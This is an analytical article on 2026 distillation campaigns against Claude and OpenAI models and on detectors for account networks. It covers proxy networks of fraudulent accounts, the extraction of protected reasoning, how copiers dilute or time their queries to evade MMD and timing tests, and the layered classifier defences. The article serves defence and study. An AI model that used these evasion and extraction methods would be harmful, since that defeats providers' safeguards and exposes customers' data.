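Even a correct match to a person doesn't prove that their employer planned the activity. An engineer might be running a private experiment, or a small team might be working without its managers' knowledge. Lambert thinks the DeepSeek traffic probably came from a small team unknown to much of the company. That explanation is much less plausible for MiniMax's 13 million exchanges, because somebody had to pay for them. The traffic's fit with MiniMax's product roadmap also supports a company project, though a busy AI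 company releases so many models that some releases would coincide with almost any long campaign.

Anthropic said it had "high confidence" in all three attributions. The methods it described could justify that confidence, but it published only totals, short descriptions and one approximate prompt as evidence. It released no sample of the traffic, even with identifying details removed, and gave no dates for the campaigns.

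### A proxy network of 20,000 accounts

Anthropic does not sell Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere. Customers in China can buy access from proxy services. The largest network that Anthropic described in February ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. It sent some requests through Anthropic's API and others through cloud companies that also offer Claude. When Anthropic banned an account, the network replaced it with a new one.

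The network also mixed distillation requests with requests from unrelated customers. Suppose 20,000 accounts each send 1,000 requests a day, and one AI company buys a million of those 20 million requests. If they are spread evenly, each account sends 50 of them, or 5% of its daily total. The other 950 might be homework questions, translations and bug fixes. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, PRADA and SEAT missed most batches this diluted.

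A provider that compares accounts can do better, because the million requests may share a template or a narrow subject even when they are spread across accounts. But the signs that connect the accounts, such as a common payment method, lead to the reseller. To attribute the copying, the provider must then use the contents and metadata of the requests to tell the reseller's customers apart. Otherwise, it will blame an AI company for other customers' requests, such as homework questions.

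Anthropic did not say whether the 20,000 accounts were among the 24,000 in its total. If they were, a single reseller controlled most of the accounts in the disclosure, and Anthropic must have sorted their traffic request by request to arrive at its figure of 16 million exchanges. It may well have done so, since it attributes the exchanges to the three companies and mentions the mixing. The reliability of that figure would then depend on the sorting method and its error rate, but Anthropic did not publish either.

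Resellers need a supply of new accounts, and Anthropic found that they most often exploited its programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, which are meant to make signing up easy. Anthropic responded by checking applicants more strictly.

### A count of exchanges is a poor measure of gain

Anthropic listed DeepSeek first, although MiniMax's total was nearly 90 times DeepSeek's. Lambert attributes the order to DeepSeek's fame in the United States and considers its 150,000 exchanges too few to matter to a major new model. Assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange, Lambert estimated a combined 150 to 400 billion tokens for Moonshot and MiniMax, which Lambert thinks could meaningfully improve a model. Lambert's own team fine-tuned its Olmo 3 model on about 20 billion tokens of this kind.

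This estimate depends heavily on the assumed length of each exchange. An average of 10,000 tokens is plausible for a coding agent that reads long files, but a grader that returns one score produces almost no text. If the average were 2,000 tokens, the total would fall to about 33 billion, which is still more than Olmo 3's set.

Lambert may also be too quick to dismiss DeepSeek's share of 150,000 exchanges. That would be a noticeable fraction of a fine-tuning dataset, which Lambert puts at around a million prompts, and Jiang's small student model learned from only 10,000. If DeepSeek wanted one narrow skill or a few good grading rubrics, 150,000 could have been plenty, though it would not have been enough to produce a new leading model.

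More data does not reliably produce a better student, either. Lambert describes cases where answers from a strong teacher unexpectedly made the student worse, and developers of open models have often found a smaller teacher more useful than the strongest one. Reinforcement learning limits the benefit further, because most of the computing goes into the student's own attempts, which a company cannot buy from Anthropic. Lambert concludes that distillation helps but is not crucial to the Chinese companies' results. Lambert has a stake in this argument too, since the Olmo models learned partly from other companies' models.

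Anthropic makes a much stronger claim, that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. It uses this claim to defend export controls on advanced chips, which it has long supported. If Chinese companies catch up by copying, their progress does not show that the controls have failed. The argument is coherent, but supporting it requires evidence of how much the rival models improved, and Anthropic provided evidence only about the queries sent to its models.

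Mahmood looks for the missing evidence in the pace of progress. Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones on average. Mahmood argues that distillation would naturally produce such a steady gap, and that independent innovation would be very unlikely to. Other explanations fit equally well. For example, a company that reads its rivals' papers and has fewer chips could also stay a steady distance behind. Mahmood concedes that the effect of distillation on Chinese AI is hard to estimate.

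Toner finds strong evidence that Chinese companies distil American models and expects them to gain at least something from it, but doubts that it is the main reason they keep up. That seems about right, because distillation can speed up or replace only some stages of training, and the company still has to carry out the rest. Kevin Xu, an investor, argues in the newsletter Interconnected that some Chinese companies don't need distillation at all, and that losing it would hurt the independent laboratories more than the technology giants, which have plenty of their own data.

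A direct test of how Claude's answers affected a model would train the same model twice, once with those answers and once without. Only the accused companies could run this test on their own models. *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (Freifeld, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, but this larger count still doesn't measure how the exchanges affected Alibaba's models.

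### The replies, and the developers' own record

Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* reports that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about the February accusations. Their silence does not show whether the accusations were true. The Chinese government's first direct reply was to a later accusation, about Moonshot's Kimi K3 model of July 2026. CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question* records that the Ministry of Commerce rejected the idea that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation was widespread in both countries.

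Many critics cared more about who was making the accusations than whether they were true. In January 2025, 404 Media ran the headline *OpenAI Furious DeepSeek Might Have Stolen All the Data OpenAI Stole From Us*, referring to OpenAI's use of other people's work without permission or payment. Anthropic got the same reception a year later. In September 2025 it had agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 a book, to authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic claims 3 Chinese companies ripped it off*).

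This weakens the developers' claim that training on someone else's text without permission is plainly wrong, though it doesn't affect whether the 24,000 accounts existed or who ran them. American companies also distil each other's models. When OpenAI's lawyer asked Elon Musk in court in 2026 whether his company xAI had distilled OpenAI's models, Musk first said that AI companies generally do this to each other. When pressed for a yes, he answered "Partly", according to Interconnects' *The distillation panic*.

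If the practice is that common, the objection to these campaigns has to rest on something else. The legal institute LawAI points to their scale, which it considers well beyond ordinary practice. Lambert points to the false identities and the tricks for extracting hidden reasoning, and would call the conduct "jailbreaking or abuse" rather than a "distillation attack". Lambert's description is also closer to what a provider can establish from its own records. The provider can show that an account gave a false identity or that a prompt tried to extract hidden reasoning, even if it never learns what the customer trained.

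## Researchers' detectors for traffic spread over many accounts, 2026

Anthropic says it has tools that detect coordination among accounts, but it has not explained how they work. Researchers outside the AI companies have published two methods in full. In June 2026 Liu and colleagues, at Florida State University, described a test that uses the text of the queries, regardless of which account sent them. In November Khilar, an independent researcher, described a test that uses only when each account's requests begin and end.

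### Comparing a window of traffic with ordinary traffic

When a copier spreads queries over many accounts, each account looks normal. Liu and colleagues therefore test a window, a batch of 1,500 queries that arrive over a short period. The queries can come from one account, several accounts or the whole API. A window with 400 maths problems may be unusual, even though each problem is unremarkable on its own.

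An encoder first turns every query into a list of numbers, so that queries with similar meanings get similar lists. The test then compares the window with a batch of past queries that the provider believes to be honest. The measure of difference is called maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), and its square is

MMD² = average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y).

Here x and x′ are two different queries from the past batch, y and y′ are two different queries from the window, and k is a similarity score between 0 and 1 that falls as two queries get further apart. The formula adds the average similarity within the past batch to the average similarity within the window, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two.

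Suppose honest queries have an average similarity of 0.50, both to each other and to past queries. An honest window then scores 0.50 + 0.50 − 2 × 0.50 = 0. A copier's queries are more similar to each other, at 0.70, and less similar to past queries, at 0.45. A window containing only the copier's queries scores 0.50 + 0.70 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.30.

Real scores vary by chance, so the provider needs a threshold. Liu and colleagues set one without any examples of copying. They drew two batches of honest queries, calculated the MMD² between them, repeated this 1,000 times, and set the threshold at the value that 95% of the scores fell below. To test a new window, they compared it with 20 different honest batches and raised an alarm if the average score was above the threshold.

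### What the window test caught

Liu and colleagues paired copying queries with normal ones in 14 combinations. The copying queries came from four published extraction methods, which used medical questions, reading-comprehension prompts in a fixed template, or text derived from Wikipedia. The normal queries came mostly from academic datasets, such as film reviews and news stories. Only one combination used real chatbot queries, the medical questions in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations.

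Researchers compared MMD with PRADA, SEAT and four other methods. Mahalanobis distance measures how far queries lie from the centre of ordinary traffic, allowing for how widely that traffic spreads in each direction. Pseudo-class energy sorts ordinary queries into clusters and scores how badly new queries fit them. DATE is a neural network that learns to recognise anomalous text, and CAP measures how much of the space of possible queries the traffic has covered.

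The table gives the percentage of windows each method flagged, averaged over the 14 pairs. The second column is the false-positive rate per window, and the others show how detection changes with the share of copying queries.

| Method | Honest windows | 5% copying | 10% | 25% | 50% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3 | 59.0 | 93.7 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2 | 70.5 | 83.2 | 91.9 | 99.0 | 100.0 |
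| Pseudo-class energy | 14.3 | 54.0 | 66.7 | 74.5 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| DATE | 12.5 | 39.7 | 56.7 | 86.1 | 95.0 | 99.3 |
| SEAT | 13.6 | 31.7 | 64.5 | 93.2 | 97.9 | 100.0 |
| CAP | 16.8 | 26.4 | 34.8 | 61.9 | 86.0 | 95.4 |
| PRADA | 7.3 | 18.9 | 25.4 | 58.2 | 66.3 | 77.8 |

MMD is the best of these detectors. Only Mahalanobis distance caught more of the most diluted windows, but it also wrongly flagged one in seven windows of legitimate traffic.

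MMD's false-positive rate was 0.3%, although a threshold set above 95% of honest scores should give a rate of about 5%. The rate was lower because Liu and colleagues set the threshold with single comparisons but scored each new window on the average of 20, which varies much less. When they used only one comparison per window, the false-positive rate rose to 5.3%.

A more serious problem is that every honest window was a random sample from the same dataset as the reference traffic. Real customers specialise, so a tutoring company's account might send only maths problems, and a window of its queries would look very different from the provider's average traffic. The 0.3% is therefore a reasonable estimate for a large mixture of customers whose habits do not change, but it is weak evidence about windows that hold a single customer's queries.

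### Why small shares are hard to see

If copying queries make up a share ρ of a window, the expected MMD² is ρ² times its value for a window containing only copying queries. In the invented example, that value was 0.30, so a 10% share would score 0.003 and a 5% share 0.00075. Halving the share cuts the expected MMD² to a quarter, which is why detection fell steeply between 10% and 5%.

A larger window helps because chance variation in the score shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of queries. On five of the pairs, MMD caught 1.2% of windows with a 5% share when each window held 100 queries, and 74.4% when it held 1,500. If the share halves, the provider needs a window four times as large to keep the same chance of detection. Matching the 74.4% rate would therefore take about 37,500 queries at a 1% share, and 3.75 million at a 0.1% share. A large provider has that much traffic, but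 its honest customers also change what they ask from week to week, and a larger window does not remove those changes.

Detection at a 5% share averaged 59.0%, but it also varied widely. MMD caught every such window when the copier used the fixed reading-comprehension template. It caught only 4% when the copier sent sentences from Wikipedia and the honest customers asked questions from two reading datasets that resemble those sentences. Copying is hardest to detect when it resembles a provider's normal business, and the coding and data analysis tasks in the campaigns Anthropic described resemble it closely.

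The test also depends on clean reference traffic. Liu and colleagues mixed copying queries into the reference to simulate a campaign that started before the provider began looking. With 1% contamination, detection at a 5% share fell from 59.7% to 31.0%. With 5% contamination, it fell to 0.3% because the windows now matched the reference, and the test flagged 62.7% of honest windows because they lacked the copying queries in the reference. A provider whose model has been copied for months without its knowledge could easily have contaminated reference traffic.

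### The same test on real weeks of chat

Khilar (2026), in *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, tried the MMD test on real WildChat traffic, one week at a time. Khilar treated each internet address as an account and replaced 50 of the accounts with simulated copiers, which together sent about 1,640 queries a week. The threshold came from earlier weeks and should have produced false alarms 1% of the time, but the actual rate was 11.6%. MMD detected 60% of campaigns that sent maths problems, 32% of those that sent programming tasks, and 1% of those that sent a broad mixture of instructions.

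The false alarms came from honest users, who also coordinate, often unintentionally. Hundreds of students may ask about the same homework before a deadline, for example. Khilar argues that a detector can identify a campaign only when the campaign's queries are more distinctive than those of any honest group in the same week. This seems right, and it means that researchers can't measure such a detector's performance without a provider's own traffic.

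Khilar then built detectors that look for a group of accounts whose queries depart from normal in the same direction. The best of them caught every maths campaign in 17 later weeks that Khilar had reserved for a single test, with false alarms in at most 1.9% of windows. It still caught between 50% and 96% of campaigns that mixed ordinary queries with the maths problems. Some disguises defeated every detector, but they made the copying less effective. The most productive campaign that escaped detection improved a small student model's maths score by 4.4 points, compared with 10.4 for an undisguised one. Khilar measured this with one small student and one maths benchmark, so the reduction could be quite different for a broad skill.

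These results also depend on unrealistically large campaigns. The copiers made up 14% to 50% of the accounts in most of the tests. When their share was 2.5% or less, none of Khilar's detectors was both sensitive and reliable.

Text-based detectors also tend to flag only some of the accounts in a campaign. In one of Khilar's tests, at least 94% of the accounts the detector flagged belonged to the copier, but these were only 12% to 31% of the copier's accounts. Khilar's November paper is mainly about how to find the rest.

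### Accounts that act in lockstep

Social networks faced a similar problem more than a decade earlier. On Facebook, spammers used fake or hijacked accounts to add Likes to their customers' Pages. A single Like doesn't show that an account belongs to a spammer, since ordinary users like Pages too. But accounts are expensive to obtain, so spammers used the same ones for many customers. *CopyCatch* (Beutel, Xu and colleagues, 2013) describes a method for finding groups of accounts that liked the same Pages at around the same time, a pattern it calls lockstep behaviour.

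CopyCatch defines a suspicious group using three settings: a number of users n, a number of Pages m, and a length of time. At least n users must all have liked the same m Pages, and their Likes for each Page must fall within one period of that length. The periods for different Pages can be months apart. In practice, CopyCatch also catches users who match on most of the Pages, so skipping one or two does not prevent detection.

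Beutel and colleagues give the example of 20 users, five Pages and one week. A spammer with 1,000 accounts and 100 customers could have every account like the first four Pages. From the fifth Page on, only 19 accounts could like each Page in any one week, because a twentieth would complete the pattern. The spammer could quickly deliver 4 × 1,000 + 96 × 19 = 5,824 Likes, instead of 100,000. More accounts would add Likes only to the first four Pages.

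Facebook used CopyCatch on its live data. Investigators checked 22 randomly chosen groups from February 2013 and found that all of them had produced their Likes by deceit, most often through malicious browser extensions. A later system, SynchroTrap, extended the idea to other repeated actions, such as uploading photos. *Uncovering Large Groups of Active Malicious Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Cao, Yang and colleagues, 2014) reported that SynchroTrap found more than two million malicious accounts in one month at Facebook and Instagram. Manual checks of a sample put the system's precision, the proportion of flagged accounts that were malicious, above 99%.

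This kind of detection is harder with API traffic. Facebook could see that 20 users had liked the same Page, but two accounts can collect training data without ever sending the same prompt. They may also take turns instead of acting in lockstep if an operator shares one queue of work among many accounts, because each request then goes to only one account.

### A ratio that shows turn-taking

A simple calculation can reveal both patterns. It divides the variance of the accounts' combined traffic by the sum of their separate variances. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean. An account that sends 9, 1, 5 and 5 requests in four successive hours has a mean of 5 and a variance of (16 + 16 + 0 + 0) / 4 = 8. In this table, that account has three different partners:

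| Partner | Partner's hourly counts | Combined counts | Variance of the total | Sum of the two variances | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes turns with it | 1, 9, 5, 5 | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 16 | 0 |
| Unrelated | 5, 5, 9, 1 | 14, 6, 14, 6 | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| Identical | 9, 1, 5, 5 | 18, 2, 10, 10 | 32 | 16 | 2 |

The ratio works because the variance of the sum of two series equals the sum of their variances plus twice their covariance, which measures whether they rise and fall together. The covariance is negative for accounts that take turns, near zero for unrelated accounts, and positive for accounts that move together. With only four hours of data, two unrelated accounts could easily give a ratio some way from 1 by chance, so a real test needs many more observations.

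Khilar calculates this ratio from the number of requests in progress at each moment instead of hourly counts. Hourly counts would miss turn-taking within seconds, and would make unrelated customers look connected because most people in one time zone are busy in the day and quiet at night. Khilar also calculates the ratio after removing such slow trends, by dividing the record into short blocks, typically of 20 seconds, and subtracting each block's average.

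### The trace that a dispatcher leaves

Khilar calls the software that chooses an account for each request a dispatcher. Behind it are workers, programs that each send a request, wait for the answer and then send the next one. Suppose eight workers share 40 accounts and each has a request in progress 80% of the time. Individual accounts switch between busy and idle, but the total can never exceed eight and usually stays close to six or seven. If the dispatcher picks accounts at random, the expected ratio is

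R = (1 − p) / (1 − p/M),

where p is the proportion of time each worker is busy and M is the number of accounts. With p = 0.8 and M = 40, R is about 0.2, while 40 independent customers would give about 1.

Other dispatchers leave more specific traces. Many cycle through a list of accounts in order, so accounts next to each other on the list tend to be busy at overlapping times. Khilar's ring test looks for this pattern in the correlations between every pair of accounts, and can recover the order of the operator's list from them. If each worker goes through the list separately, a new request usually starts on the next account just after an answer ends on the current one. The successor test checks whether each account has one other account that regularly follows it in this way.

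Khilar tested whether a pattern could be chance by shifting each account's record in time by a different random amount. This keeps the account's own rhythm but breaks any link with the others. Repeating it about 40 times shows how large the ring and successor results get by chance. Each test's z-score is the number of standard deviations between the real result and the average of the shifted ones, and a score above 6 raises an alarm.

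Khilar first tried the method on a small open model running on one graphics processor, with 400 simulated human users and several kinds of dispatcher. These results come from a 40-minute run:

| Group of accounts | Ratio R | Ring z-score | Successor z-score | What the detector concluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 ordinary users | 1.112 | 0.9 | 0.1 | No shared dispatcher |
| Copier, random choice of account | 0.096 | 2.8 | −13.0 | Random choice |
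| Copier, one shared list | 0.122 | 47.9 | −5.0 | Shared list |
| Copier, a separate list for each worker | 0.089 | 1.2 | 79.5 | Separate lists |
| Reseller using accounts in order | 1.173 | 50.8 | −9.2 | Shared list, used by a reseller |
| Honest company | 0.097 | −3.3 | −7.3 | Random choice |

The detector classified all 12 groups in this run correctly, including six that the table omits. Only the ring test detected the reseller. The reseller's ratio stayed near 1 because its customers send requests without waiting for each other's answers, so nothing keeps the total steady.

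### Tests on production traffic

Khilar then used three hours of records from Chutes, a public service that runs open models. Each hour had 1,611 to 3,069 accounts with at least ten requests. The records had no known copying campaigns, so Khilar added 11 simulated groups, using real answer times from the same hour. Khilar adjusted the method on one hour, froze the code, and ran it once on each of the other two.

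The detector classified 10 of the 11 added groups as expected in every hour. It wrongly flagged up to 4% of randomly chosen groups of real accounts, so a provider that tested thousands of random groups would still get many false alarms.

The most useful result concerns what Khilar calls forensic expansion, in which the provider already suspects a few accounts, perhaps because of their prompts or a shared payment card, and wants to find the others. The method scores every other account on whether it is busy when the suspected accounts are idle, starts sending requests just after theirs end, or is busy at the same moments. To choose among these scores, it hides each suspected account in turn and checks which score is best at finding the hidden account.

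Khilar gave the method a random 20% of the accounts in each simulated group. For four of the dispatcher types, the method ranked a remaining member of the group above an unrelated account 94% to 100% of the time within 20 minutes of traffic. In the earlier tests on the small model, the figure was only 76% for a dispatcher that chose the least busy account and 50%, no better than guessing, for agents that kept one account throughout a task.

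A detector with a high ranking score can still flag the wrong accounts when campaign accounts are rare. In one of those tests, Khilar took as many accounts from the top of the ranking as the campaign contained. With random choice of account, 72% of them belonged to the campaign. That is accurate enough for choosing which accounts to investigate, but not for banning them all.

The method did much worse with no suspects to start from, and failed to find the simulated shared-list group in either test hour. Unrelated accounts produce many small correlations by chance, so the time needed to find a real pattern grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Khilar estimated from the simulations that finding a strong pattern among 100,000 accounts would take 3.4 hours, but the real traffic suggested that such estimates should be about 2.8 times longer.

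In the hour used for development, the search found a real group of 46 accounts. Each had completed between 183 and 191 requests, almost all to the same model. Random assignment would have spread their counts by about 14 either side of the average, so some software was almost certainly dividing the requests equally among them. Khilar found a similar group of 56 accounts in another hour, but only after rerunning the search on the busiest accounts. Nobody outside Chutes knows who controlled either group, and sharing accounts this way may be legitimate there.

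Khilar also proposed an active test, in which the provider delays the end of randomly chosen answers by about 150 milliseconds. If the next request on another account is also late, the same worker probably sent both requests. Because the provider randomises the delays itself, it can calculate exactly how likely such a result is by chance. The test slowed answers by 76 milliseconds on average, and Khilar recommends it only for accounts already under suspicion. A client that varies its own timing can hide the effect.

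Khilar wrote down 68 predictions before running the experiments, and 52 held. Publishing the 16 failures makes the successes more believable, especially because most of the failures involved searches without a suspect or the limits of specific tests.

### Simulated copiers, honest companies and shared proxies

Neither paper tested its detector on a confirmed copying campaign. Liu and colleagues used queries from published extraction methods, most of them designed for older and simpler language models. Khilar wrote all the simulated campaigns, although some ran on a widely used open-source tool for distributing requests that a real operator might well choose. The expansion tests also started from a random 20% of accounts, which is a convenient assumption. A real alarm would tend to flag the most conspicuous accounts, which may not be typical of the others, and it may also flag innocent ones.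 When half the starting accounts were wrong, Khilar's ranking score fell by 5 to 15 percentage points.

Real operators can also adapt to a detector. Khilar proves that no timing test can catch accounts whose activity is statistically identical to that of independent customers. Organising a campaign this way barely slowed it when the provider's limits on each account were loose, but reduced its speed by about 40% when the limits were tight and the operator could run few workers at once. This gives providers a reason to keep limits tight for new accounts even if the detector catches nobody.

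Honest companies are harder to distinguish from copiers, because they may use the same software for the same purpose. The honest company in Khilar's test shared one queue of work among ten accounts, and the detector put it in the same class as a copier. Expansion found its accounts more reliably than it found those of any simulated copier. A provider can set aside accounts that openly belong to one billing customer, but an agency or a reseller may have a good reason to keep its accounts separate.

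Tests based on text have the same weakness. In Khilar's October paper, ten accounts that were only checking a model's scores on a public set of maths problems set off the best detector every time. Khilar also shows that if a group of honest accounts behaves exactly as a campaign would in a proportion π of weeks, a test with a false-alarm rate of at most α can catch the campaign in at most α/π of weeks. For example, if honest benchmarking looks like copying in one week out of ten, and the provider accepts false alarms in 1% of weeks, no test of the queries can catch more than 10% of campaigns. The number of innocent customers an alarm would affect depends on how common this kind of benchmarking is among the provider's customers.

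Shared proxies make both methods less reliable. A window of a reseller's traffic may look unusual just because its customers write in Chinese, while any copying is a small part of the traffic. If the reseller forwards real people's requests, their text may be indistinguishable from other customers' text. Khilar did not simulate this case in the October paper. Khilar cites Anthropic's report of a relay that forwarded almost 300,000 requests in ten days through 5,380 accounts. That is about six requests per account per day, whereas the tests on Chutes excluded accounts with fewer than ten requests in an hour.

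A busier reseller may be easy to find, as the ring test showed. The provider would then have grounds to act against unauthorised resale, but it would still have to tell the reseller's customers apart.

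## Campaigns against hidden reasoning and the developers' response, July to November 2026

Khilar's tests on Chutes excluded accounts with fewer than ten requests in an hour. In July 2026 OpenAI faced a campaign in which the average account sent far fewer than that. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that the activity dated back to 1 July and grew slowly. On 24 and 25 July, 4,000 users sent 16,000 prompts that fitted one extraction pattern, or about four each over the two days. OpenAI had counted 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it says it had fully disrupted the operation.

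The operators got OpenAI's models to expose protected reasoning. OpenAI says the operators did not break its encryption, compromise a database or gain direct access to stored conversations, which would mean they did not take other customers' data.

Four prompts in two days is light use, so no limit on volume would have caught these accounts. OpenAI could identify them from the content of their prompts. Once it knew what the extraction attempts looked like, it could search all its users' traffic for the same pattern. A provider that does not yet know the pattern cannot run this search, and OpenAI called the extraction method novel.

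Ruberry (2026), in *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*, described OpenAI's accusation as one of "wide-scale distillation". The number of users was large, but the 16,000 prompts were few compared with the millions in Anthropic's February disclosure. If all the prompts had worked, they would have produced somewhat more examples than Jiang used to train a small student model, which could be enough to teach a narrow skill.

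OpenAI said that people working on behalf of Moonshot were behind a "core cluster" of the activity, and that it was unclear whether the rest was related. The 15,000 users may therefore include several operators who had learned the same technique. OpenAI published no technical evidence linking the activity to Moonshot, and Johnson reports that the company declined to provide any "for security reasons".

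OpenAI banned the accounts, tightened its sign-up and infrastructure controls, expanded its network monitoring and fixed the bug the operators had used. It also notified other developers, because it believed their models had the same weakness. Outside researchers reported a similar vulnerability to OpenAI in August.

### Seven companies in Anthropic's September report

Anthropic gave a much longer account of its own cases that month in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). It attributed campaigns since February to seven Chinese companies and published totals for five of them. For the daily averages in this table, "between May and July" is taken to mean all three months.

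| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day | Main use of Claude, according to Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million | Reasoning traces for training its Qwen models |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 | Answering its own customers' requests and saving some of the exchanges |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 | The same, for selected customers |
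| Zhipu | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 | Cleaning up reasoning traces, grading, writing tasks |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 | Redoing its own users' sessions to make training data |

These add up to about 190 million exchanges, compared with 16 million in February. Alibaba's total alone is more than five times the figure Anthropic gave in June. Copying may have grown that much, but Anthropic had also improved its detection, so some of the increase may be copying it would previously have missed.

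The totals also measure different things. Zhipu, which sells its models abroad as Z.ai, used most of its exchanges to clean up text it had already collected, so one training example could account for two or more exchanges. Moonshot saved "at least a portion" of the exchanges it relayed, so an unknown share of its 23 million may never have become training data.

Anthropic says it is highly confident in its attributions. For some of the hacking and fraud cases in the same report, it lists domains and network addresses that other companies can check, but it offers no such list for the distillation cases. It does describe evidence, missing in February, of what happened to the answers after they left the API. SenseTime used Claude to write its distillation software and to launch and monitor training runs, and Alibaba used it to develop infrastructure for building models. When an engineer asks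 Claude to fix the program that turns Claude's answers into training data, the provider can see what the answers are for. Anthropic does not say that it relied on such requests, but they would explain how it can name the Qwen versions that Alibaba trained on Claude's answers.

Anthropic also says that in its own research, distillation brought significant gains in coding, tool use and reasoning from fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. This makes it more plausible that the campaigns were worth their cost, but it does not measure what any of the seven companies gained.

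### Real customers' requests as cover

Moonshot and DeepSeek obtained many of their prompts from their own customers. Anthropic says both companies silently forwarded requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers as if their own models had written them. DeepSeek targeted people who used its models through certain coding tools, and Moonshot ran the 5,380-account relay that Khilar cites.

Detectors that analyse prompts have little to find in such traffic, because the requests come from real people doing real work. The provider has to rely on the accounts and their metadata, or on the company's later attempts to extract the reasoning.

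The customers lost control of their data in the process. Anthropic describes an engineer at a large Chinese state-owned company who thought the model was Moonshot's Kimi and gave it internal code and working passwords. DeepSeek relayed requests that contained credentials for a Russian government database. Anthropic's investigators learned this by examining the contents of the requests, which shows how much a provider can learn about people who never chose to be its customers.

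Xiaomi answered its users with its own MiMo models, then sent the saved sessions to Claude to produce better training data. Anthropic suspects that Xiaomi offered a free trial of one model to attract developers whose sessions it could use. Most of the traffic to Claude began just as the trial was ending, which fits that explanation, but Xiaomi could also have run an ordinary promotion and noticed afterwards how useful the data was.

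The last two companies needed to send few or no suspicious queries themselves. SenseTime bought transcripts from vendors, who had collected them from people using Claude through other companies' applications. MiniMax used a shell company to set up a proxy service that sold access to Anthropic's and OpenAI's models but not to any Chinese models, including MiniMax's own. Anthropic infers that MiniMax wanted to harvest the exchanges. That is likely given MiniMax's record, though reselling Claude in China is also a way to make money.

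### Why no single volume limit works

The two disclosures give enough detail to estimate how hard each operator used its accounts:

| Activity | Accounts or users | Requests | Requests per account per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's July campaign, peak | 4,000 | 16,000 in two days | 2 |
| Moonshot's relay | 5,380 | Almost 300,000 in ten days | 6 |
| Xiaomi | Over 1,500 | Over 400,000 in 20 days | 13 |
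| Zhipu's cleaning of traces | 273 | 770,609 in ten days | 280 |
| Alibaba, peak | Over 3,500 | Nearly 3 million in a day | 860 |

The Zhipu figure assumes that all the counted exchanges went through the 273 accounts. Even if it is fairly inaccurate, the most heavily used accounts sent hundreds of times as many requests as the least used. A limit of 500 requests a day would have stopped Alibaba's accounts without affecting the other four operations, and a limit of five would have cut off a large share of honest customers.

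Heavy use of each account lets an operator manage with fewer accounts, but it also gives a timing test such as Khilar's more data. The July operators sent only two requests per account per day. At that rate, two accounts under one dispatcher might never have requests in progress in the same hour, and a timing test would find nothing.

### Banning accounts and blocking requests

Anthropic's first layer of defence is to look for accounts that belong to proxy networks, using metadata and signs of irregular activity. Anthropic then tries to identify the organisation behind the accounts before it acts, instead of banning them one at a time, because the organisation can switch to other accounts. During Alibaba's campaign, Anthropic banned a first pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts, and Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool. Some accounts in the second pool were also carrying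 requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi.

However, an extra week of investigation would allow another 11 million exchanges at Alibaba's average rate. A provider can prevent some of these by blocking the most harmful requests while it investigates, but each block warns the operator.

Anthropic may demand proof of identity from accounts that appear to be reselling Claude or used from a country it does not serve, and it bans those that fail to provide it. This raises the price of each new account. Identity checks are less effective against stolen credentials, which Anthropic says resellers also use, because the account belongs to a real customer who may pass the check.

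Classifiers form the second layer, and estimate how likely a request or an answer is to be part of an extraction attempt. OpenAI uses classifiers on both sides of the model, and also trains the model itself to resist. A request therefore passes through these stages:

1. An input classifier reads the request and can block it.
2. The model answers, and its training should stop it from revealing protected reasoning.
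3. An output classifier reads the answer before the customer does. O’Shei notes that it also scans the text that the model sends to outside tools.

If each stage misses one attempt in ten and the misses are independent, only one attempt in a thousand gets past all three (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001). The misses are unlikely to be fully independent, because wording that hides a request's purpose from the input classifier may also hide it from the model. In the extreme case, where every stage misses the same tenth of attempts, three stages catch no more than one would.

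### Limits on reusing reasoning

The third layer limits what a customer can do with reasoning the model has already produced. A model needs its earlier reasoning during a long task, so the provider has to keep it available to the model across requests without showing it to the customer. Someone trying to copy the model can therefore target this earlier reasoning as well as new reasoning.

OpenAI now ties protected reasoning to the conversation that produced it. If a customer edits an earlier message, the API drops the reasoning that came after that message. Anthropic introduced a similar rule, called preserved thinking, with its Fable 5.1 model. New API accounts cannot change the instructions, tools or messages that come before Claude's reasoning. Claude also summarises its internal reasoning before it responds, which makes a stolen transcript less useful for training.

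These limits apply to everyone, so the provider does not have to guess who is copying, as it does with detection. But they also affect honest developers, some of whom edit earlier messages or want the full reasoning to check an agent's work.

### What Anthropic's October figures measure

In October Anthropic reported that its new methods had cut the number of reasoning tokens that copiers extracted by around 90 to 99%, based on what its *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) calls "early evidence". Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026), a Reuters story, quotes the company as saying that the number was "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". This figure would not reflect copying that collects only final answers or uses Claude as a grader.

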